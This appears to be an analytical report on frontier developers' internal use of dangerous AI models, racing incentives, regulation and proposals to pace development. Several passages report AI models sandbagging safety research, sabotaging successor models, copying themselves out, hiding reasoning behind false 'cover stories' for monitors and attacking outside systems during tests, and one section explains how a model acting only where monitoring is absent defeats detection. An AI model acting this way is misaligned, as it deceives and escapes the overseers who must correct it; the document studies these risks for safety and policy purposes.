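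Under Carlsmith's decision rule, a developer compares deployment with the best alternative, which is often internal use. Suppose a model would earn its developer 6 units from sales and 4 from faster research. The developer's expected loss would be 9 if it released the model, mostly from misuse by customers, and 2 if it used the model only internally.

| Choice | Benefit to the developer | Expected loss to the developer | Net value |
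|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model and use it inside | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Use it only inside | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer would choose internal use. If the expected harm to society were ten times the developer's loss, internal use would cause 20 units of harm, compared with 90 for release. But it would still be worse for society than a halt unless the model's internal work brought the public more than 20 units of benefit. Although these numbers are invented, a company may follow its self-interest in the same way, withholding a dangerous model from release but using it internally instead of choosing the halt that the optimist expects.

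### How harm can arise without release

In its August report, Anthropic judged that its own use of its models was more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment it knew about or misalignment that appeared only in some contexts. Anthropic's staff give a model more access than customers do to things it could damage, including the code, data and tests that produce the next model.

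The report lists eight ways a model might cause such harm, and six of them could begin entirely inside the developer. The model might work below its ability on safety research, or deliberately spoil particular studies. It might hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt a later model's training data. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

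If Model 2 sabotaged a later model by hiding a fault in training data it generated, deleting Model 2 would not remove the fault. A developer that used a suspect model to assess that same model might also miss faults that need repair. AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a company's safety assessments, so version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends that developers treat key evidence as possibly manipulated by the systems under assessment.

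Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's list focuses too much on deliberate plots. He points to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents trying to finish a task also corrupted the company's training process. In his view, agents that carelessly pursue ordinary goals can damage safety research as badly as agents that conspire. A developer may therefore find no sign of scheming and still have a serious problem.

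A model can also leave the company without anyone deciding to release it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay for the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that dangerous systems can spread through theft or accident once they exist, and cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Withholding a model doesn't reduce its value to a thief and may increase it, because the thief can't buy the same abilities. A thief with the weights can also run the model without a public product's filters and account bans. The only complete protection against theft is not to have the model, which is why the essay argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky before anyone builds them.

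Protections can also fail in the tools a company gives to people working for it. In The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Lü reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, along with the logs that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic's later review found no evidence of misuse. The models were less capable than those of late 2026, but the case is direct evidence against assuming that a company controls non-public use more tightly than its public products.

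Models have also attacked outside systems during tests that their developers believed were contained. Anthropic found several such incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. An unreleased model carried out one of the break-ins, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

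Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. It seems to have done so only because of that disclosure, so having the logs had offered little protection until then. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed its higher rating of misalignment risk to uncertainty after these disclosures.

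The remaining danger is that the company, or a few people in it, could gain too much power. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that if recursive self-improvement happened mainly inside one company, that company's abilities could grow far beyond what the public or government knew about. The company might then gain economic or political power that existing institutions could not check, even if its models did exactly what it wanted.

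*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and experts, any of whom could refuse. A leader with exclusive access to AI systems that did their work would need fewer people to cooperate. The systems might also have secret loyalties (hidden instructions to serve one person), which they could pass on when they helped build their successors.

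No frontier developer is known to have tried anything like this, and AI systems would still need access to weapons or institutions to govern a country. But Anthropic's policy recommends that companies restrict every insider's use of models past the threshold for AI research, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is only a recommendation to the industry, and it would be difficult to enforce because the staff running the controls would usually work for the chief executive.

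### Employees' doubts about release

The debate over internal use reached the press on 24 November, when the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

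Those people said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the monitors. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another debate was over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that they would put profit first.

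Public evidence supports parts of this account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the company clearly had abilities it was not selling. Astra's control over its written reasoning makes the reports of hidden reasoning more plausible. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The claims about failed containment and cover stories in the newest models are harder to assess because they rest on the article's unnamed sources. "Difficult to contain" might describe a model that escaped a deliberately weak test environment or one that defeated the company's best security. Worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common their doubts are.

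An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and mentioned a recent training delay that gave the company more time for security work.

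Some people favour keeping the strongest models inside the company while selling products made with them, for example in science, mathematics or business. The public would get some of the benefits, and the lack of direct access could prevent many kinds of misuse. But this could also greatly weaken the developer's commercial reason to make the model safe enough for release. In the earlier example, internal use was worth 2 to the company because it gave up all 6 units of sales. If such products recovered 4 of those 6 without adding to its expected loss, internal use would be worth 6, and the company could profitably keep using a dangerous model indefinitely.

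### When internal use would lower the risk

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company reduces the risk most when the danger comes mainly from outsiders. A model that gives clear instructions for a biological weapon but otherwise behaves well is much safer with a few thousand users whose activity is logged than with the public. If the danger is that the model itself will sabotage research or break out, internal use leaves it where it has the most access. A developer could then reduce the risk only by limiting what the model does, for example by using it only for research on its own faults in an isolated system. Heavy use for coding and data generation, as with Model 2, goes well beyond such limits.

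The monitoring must also catch most serious misbehaviour. Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause harm through its internal work, that many of them would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors detect each attempt with probability c, and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one in n attempts is

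1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

With c = 20%, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is about 99%, so even weak monitoring can work against a model that keeps trying. But a model that copies its weights to an outside computer may need to succeed only once, and the chance of catching a single attempt is still 20%. The attempts may also not be independent. If the model can tell where monitoring is absent and acts only there, the company is no more likely to catch it in 20 attempts than in one.

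Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately for the first reason, but still thinks its safeguards would probably stop them. Mowshowitz doubts that the company could reliably prevent a future model from copying itself out of its systems. He also questions whether the company would notice, given how long its summer incidents went undetected. The wider monitoring announced at the end of August partly addresses that objection, but it would not help much against a model that could disguise its reasoning.

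The time a dangerous model spends inside the company reduces the risk only if staff use that time to repair it. Suppose repairs would take 12 months without the model's help, and the model lets the company build a more dangerous successor in 6. Unless the model also cuts the repair time to 6 months or less, the company will have a second dangerous model before it has repaired the first. The company could avoid this by using the model for safety work before letting it help build a successor. Outsiders would struggle to verify a promise to do this, because the same code and experiments often serve both purposes.

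### Which rules reach internal use

Anthropic's own policy requires some disclosure. Under version 3.0, its risk reports cover all its public models, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. A model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. Anthropic must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of that determination, and must examine in its next report whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

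The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, which could come some time after staff start using the model. A model that does most of a researcher's work under light supervision might also not count as "fully autonomous". Anthropic can voluntarily cover additional models, and the amount it disclosed about Model 2 suggests that it is sometimes more open than the narrowest reading of its rules requires.

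California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses internal use more explicitly than most AI laws. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company.

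Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. State law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so the public may not learn of a danger that officials know about. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the ones in the summer of 2026 might therefore not count.

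New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for purposes such as development and testing. The governor and legislature later replaced that ban with disclosure rules close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

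The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. It exempts research and development before that point, but its introductory text says that models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That text also suggests that the Act may cover internal use that is essential to a product or service the company sells. Using a model to write a product's code or training data might qualify, but a company could argue that it doesn't.

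The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with their legal duties. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life and to protect against insiders, including models that try to copy out their own weights or commit sabotage. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model succeeding in copying out its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. But their full safety report on a model is due around the time they place it on the market, so a model that never reaches the market may never trigger that deadline. The European Commission has been able to enforce the legal duties since 2 August 2026.

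| Rule | What it requires for internal use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | A published discussion of internal models that it judges to pose significant extra risk | Within 30 days of that judgement |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework covering internal use, and confidential summaries of risk assessments | Since January 2026; summaries usually every three months |
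| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure rules close to California's, with faster incident reports | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk management and security throughout a model's life; uncertain reach for models never sold | Full report around market launch; serious security breaches within five days |

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) find that companies can exploit unclear definitions to keep internal systems outside the American and European rules, and that regulators depend on companies for most of what they know. They also criticise assessments made at a single point in time, because developers keep changing the systems they use internally. If companies report every three months, a summary may describe a model that staff have already replaced with a stronger one.

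## Why a developer may go ahead because its rivals will

If a developer expects its competitors to deploy a model as dangerous as its own, it may decide that stopping all use of its model, inside the company as well as outside, would give up the lead without making anyone safer. Researchers have studied this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Fear of extinction can slow the race in some of their game-theory models but not in others. Whether it does depends largely on how sure each developer is that its rivals will go ahead.

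### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

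No team wants a disaster, but each can gain by cutting its precautions a little. Suppose the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. Its loss is the added risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

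s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Each of the five would probably have lost anyway, so it gives up less by gambling. If the enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and the risk with five drops to 60%.

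Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capability. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability matters twice as much as before (μ = 2):

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

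When every team's capability is public, the leading team can see how close the next one is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none if the lead is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks in the hope of winning. In that case, adding teams can lower the overall risk if winning depends much more on capability than on risk-taking, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

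This result complicates the case for openness, because publishing more about an AI system's capabilities could lead developers in a close race to take more risks. Frontier developers release systems every few months, so they already know roughly how close their rivals are. But the argument doesn't apply well to evidence about dangers and safeguards, which Cotra wants evaluators to publish, because in the model every team already knows the odds of disaster, no team can learn a better safeguard from another, and no outsider can punish a careless team.

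### When rivals share the catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, so their model can't show what happens as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines that question. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, can each deploy a system that would bring a prize V. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer a loss D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader invests I, and the follower gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

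Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a rival compares them. Leading is better than following by

(1 − 2S)πV − I

Under what Tan calls the "cancellation effect", a developer that is certain its rival will deploy has the same reason to deploy first whether the damage (D) is a bad recession or the end of civilisation.

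Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system is 80% likely to be safe, the prize is 100, the investment is 10 and each rival would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Each rival would therefore rather lead, even though the leader expects a heavy loss.

On these figures, a rival prefers leading to following whenever the prize is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 10,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 2,512.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy at a loss. (Tan's proof has a sign error, but this conclusion is right.) He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Waiting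 is then worth about 0, so fear of D holds both sides back.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, leading reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Tan reads statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, as examples of this reasoning, and Coxon described something similar among Anthropic's staff. Two developers can both reason this way in good faith, each believing that the other is the careless one.

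### How sure a developer must be

Tan's conclusion relies on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Waiting then can't prevent the catastrophe, so its size makes no difference to the decision.

A simple extension of his model, which is not in his paper, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose both rivals get 0 if neither deploys, and let r be the chance that the rival deploys while this developer waits. Deploying is still worth −130, and waiting is worth −200 × r. Deploying is therefore the better choice only if

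r > 130 / 200 = 65%

| Assumptions | Value of deploying | Value of waiting if the rival deploys | Deploy only if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs 1,000, both systems 80% safe | −130 | −200 | 65% |
| Catastrophe costs 10,000, both systems 80% safe | −1,930 | −2,000 | 96.5% |
| Catastrophe costs 1,000, rival's system 60% safe | −130 | −400 | 32.5% |
| Catastrophe costs 10,000, rival's system 60% safe | −1,930 | −4,000 | 48% |

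When a developer is unsure whether its rival will deploy, the size of the catastrophe matters again. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, a developer that considers its rival equally careful will wait unless it is almost certain that the rival will deploy, which supports the optimist's argument about self-preservation. But a developer that considers its rival careless will deploy on much weaker suspicions. If it puts the risk of catastrophe from the rival's system at 60%, it will deploy whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so, however large the catastrophe.

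More competitors also make a developer less likely to wait, because r is the chance that at least one of them deploys. A developer facing one rival with a 30% chance of deploying would wait. If it faced three such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one deployed would be about 66%, just enough to make it go ahead.

The figures leave out the safety improvements both sides could make while waiting. If a joint delay raised the chance of safety to 98%, leading would be worth 68 and following −20. Rivals equally likely to lead or follow could then expect 24 each from waiting together, instead of 0. The threshold in the first row would rise only modestly, from 65% to about 69%, because a developer would still mainly fear being the only one to wait.

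### When holding back can be stable

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting both sides choose. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance x, below 50%, of being first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c.

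Against a rival that holds back, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 30%, so the gain is 16. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If c is 40, the payoffs to a country are:

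| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 4 |
| Accelerate | 36 | 20 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and this kind is often called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to show how a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds them alone can take what it wants from the other. Using them under mutual deterrence is a stag hunt, because each side prefers to refrain as long as the other does.

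Tan's cancellation effect also appears here. If the rival accelerates, a country loses c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 16 however large c is. In both papers, therefore, fear of catastrophe won't restrain anyone who is certain that the rival is racing. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas acceleration is now the default.

Tan is right that the race has begun, but developers choose again with each new model whether to go ahead. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had said it did not need to pause. That is hard to explain if each company always acts as though its rival will race. Still, OpenAI's delay lasted only weeks, and there was little reason to think that Astra would decide the race. Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize, but in the current market second place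 is worth a great deal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, investors reportedly valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion in their last private funding rounds.

With the invented figures used earlier, leading stops being the better choice once the follower gets about 44% of the prize, or 50% if the leader has already made the investment. Restraint may therefore be easier while AI remains an ordinary, if very large, business. It would become harder if developers believed the next model could improve itself so quickly that no rival would ever catch up.

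Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result when they repeat the game over many rounds. Any round might produce AGI and end the race, and the countries earn returns until then. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives, and that a steady pace earns 1 more in each round without AGI. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI in a given round is below one in seven. Companies, though, may earn more by moving fast, because an early release brings in customers.

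Countries can also threaten to accelerate in later rounds if the other side cheats. The threat deters cheating only if the race is likely to continue for a long time and each side can detect cheating. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would help a developer that could see its rival was far behind, since it would have time to be careful. But he warns that near the end of the race, a developer that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system first. Root (2026) is gloomier about a single round between the United States and China in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

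Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. Rivals could agree to share the prize, or a regulator could require the leader to put up a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both rivals' losses, the deposit would have to be twice D. In the worked example that is 2,000, or twenty times the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

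### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable accident would not bring rivals together, though many people expect it to. An accident might persuade both sides that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels, so the pressure to deploy first stays the same. If each side also believes that it is the more careful one, the saviour premium grows and the accident speeds up the race. He thinks an accident would help only if it was bad enough to make governments and developers introduce measures like the deposit or the shared prize.

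This prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In the extended example, an accident that raised the estimated loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the threshold for deploying from 65% to 96.5%. An accident might also make both sides less confident in their safeguards. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 50%, with the loss still at 1,000, deploying would be worth −460 and following −500, and the threshold would rise to 92%.

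A public accident can also change what each side expects of the other. If both sides see it and each knows that the other is alarmed, r may fall, and restraint becomes more attractive to both. But if each concludes that the other is reckless, r rises, and so does the advantage of getting there first. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman called for a slower pace, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Tan's argument therefore shows that fear alone won't always stop a race, but not that public accidents can never help to stop one.

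### What the drug industry suggests

Carlsmith gives the example of drug companies, which compete to be first without a general collapse in safety. This is evidence that a race doesn't have to end in recklessness.

Tan's payoffs help explain why. A dangerous medicine hurts the maker's own customers, which costs the maker money through lawsuits, lost sales and the withdrawal of the product. Its competitor loses little and may even gain. If the whole loss of 1,000 in the worked example fell on the leader, leading would still be worth −130 but following would be worth 0, so a company would wait even if it was certain that its rival would go ahead. Regulators strengthen this effect by making every company finish its trials before it can sell, so a company would gain nothing by skipping them.

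Some dangers from AI hurt the developer responsible but not its rivals. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, for example, its victims can sue the company that made it. Carlsmith's comparison works well for such cases and shows that a rich prize for the winner doesn't by itself ruin safety. The comparison works less well for a system that escapes human control, because the harm would also reach developers that had held back.

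International competition is another difference between AI and medicines. Fortune (2026) pointed out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, in an article about a dispute between Amodei and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks had objected that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their queues, and would handicap the United States against China. Such a handicap matters less with medicines, because a foreign company must satisfy the American regulator before it can sell to Americans. A Chinese developer could gain a military or scientific advantage from AI without selling anything in the United States. An American regulator could therefore end the race between American companies, but would need China's cooperation to end the race between the two countries.

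### What happens when one company refuses

Developers have some reason to expect a competitor to take their place if they hold back. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

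Restraint can also attract customers. In the days after the refusal, Claude rose to the top of the download charts in Apple's App Store, though the loss of a government customer was probably more serious than the gain in downloads. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for their predicament. He told Axios that they had resisted regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into laws that would also bind their rivals.

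### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, 2026). It said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced developers, with rules on what would trigger it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Four days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development.

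Employees went further on 28 July. In a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, and a Democratic congressman had endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

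The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming burst of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

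Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The letter asked for the means to slow down later but committed nobody to doing so, which makes it much easier for competitors to agree on.

The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies see the race as a trap and would like a way out. It is weaker evidence of whether their employers would hold back. In the coordination game above, a country that accelerates gets 36 if its rival holds back and only 20 if the rival accelerates too, so even a country that plans to accelerate has a reason to praise restraint. An action that requires a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's training pause in August, is more convincing than a signature.

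On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei called for a joint slowdown the same month.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, soon after Anthropic's proposal. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

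Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even without a formal pact, customers could sue, arguing that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

The public record would only partly support those customers' case. Several leaders called for a slower pace within a few months of one another. But the companies often acted differently, most obviously in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not. Competitors may lawfully make similar decisions if each decides independently, so the customers would have to show an actual agreement.

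Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation, because lawyers may advise executives at rival developers to stop talking to one another. If developers can't discuss their plans, each has to guess what the others will do. In the extended example, a developer deploys if it puts the chance that the others will deploy above 65%. Antitrust law mainly obstructs private agreements between rivals, which are the quickest kind to arrange. It does not stop a developer from pausing alone, and it would not normally stop a government from imposing the same limit on every developer.

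### Pressure from the stock market

The Next Web reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, three days before it called for an option to pause. OpenAI filed on 8 June, the day it proposed an international body that could slow development. The charitable reading is that both companies wanted rules that would apply equally to their competitors. The Next Web also suggests a less charitable one, that the companies gave up nothing by issuing the warnings and would protect their reputations if something went wrong.

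A listed company reports its results every quarter, and its shares may fall if it delays a product. In the extended example, suppose investors take 20 units off the value of any developer that waits, whatever its rival does. The developer would then deploy if it thought its rival was more than 55% likely to go ahead, down from 65%. A long slowdown could also hurt many ordinary savers, who might oppose it. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of Americans' wealth was in those shares.

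So far the listings have not prevented short delays, such as OpenAI's in the summer and the one Anthropic announced in November, the month its shares began trading. Investors may welcome a delay that avoids a disaster or a lawsuit. Neither company has yet had to tell shareholders that it would withhold its best product for a year while a competitor sold its own.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

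To slow down together, developers need a measure of progress that applies to all of them. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that this was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's own code.

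Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he expects current methods of checking models to work less well at the same time. He therefore wants developers to commit to a common limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. This resembles the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2023, except that it would apply to the whole industry, so if one developer stopped at the limit, its rivals would stop there too.

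The measure has a technical problem, which is that companies differ in how they divide text into tokens, the pieces that models read. A LessWrong commentator in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 130. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 200 scores 0.65. The second would appear to be past the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, and the first far from it. Developers could fix this by measuring error per character, but they would also need a shared test text that nobody had trained on. Pachocki does allow for other measurements alongside perplexity.

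Publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki acknowledges this but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs it. The harm could be more than commercial, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals that can see how close they are may take more risks. A binding limit would reduce this danger, since a developer would gain less from being slightly ahead if everyone had to stop at the same point. Publishing the figures without one could make matters worse.

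Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the idea further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Because the limits would change over time, the education technology writer Stephen Downes dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

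That judgement is harsh, because a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could still stop a developer for a long time. But the proposal leaves the most important details open. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not set the threshold or said how a developer would pass. Astra was much harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict check might therefore have blocked a model OpenAI was already selling, while a lenient one would let its rivals release similar models.

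## How the least cautious actor can decide for all

A common limit on AI development would have to cover every capable developer, because one that went ahead could undo the restraint of all the others. That developer might be neither greedy nor afraid of losing a race. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is best for everybody, harmful steps happen too often when each relies on their own judgement, because the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

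One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, however many others decided against it. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

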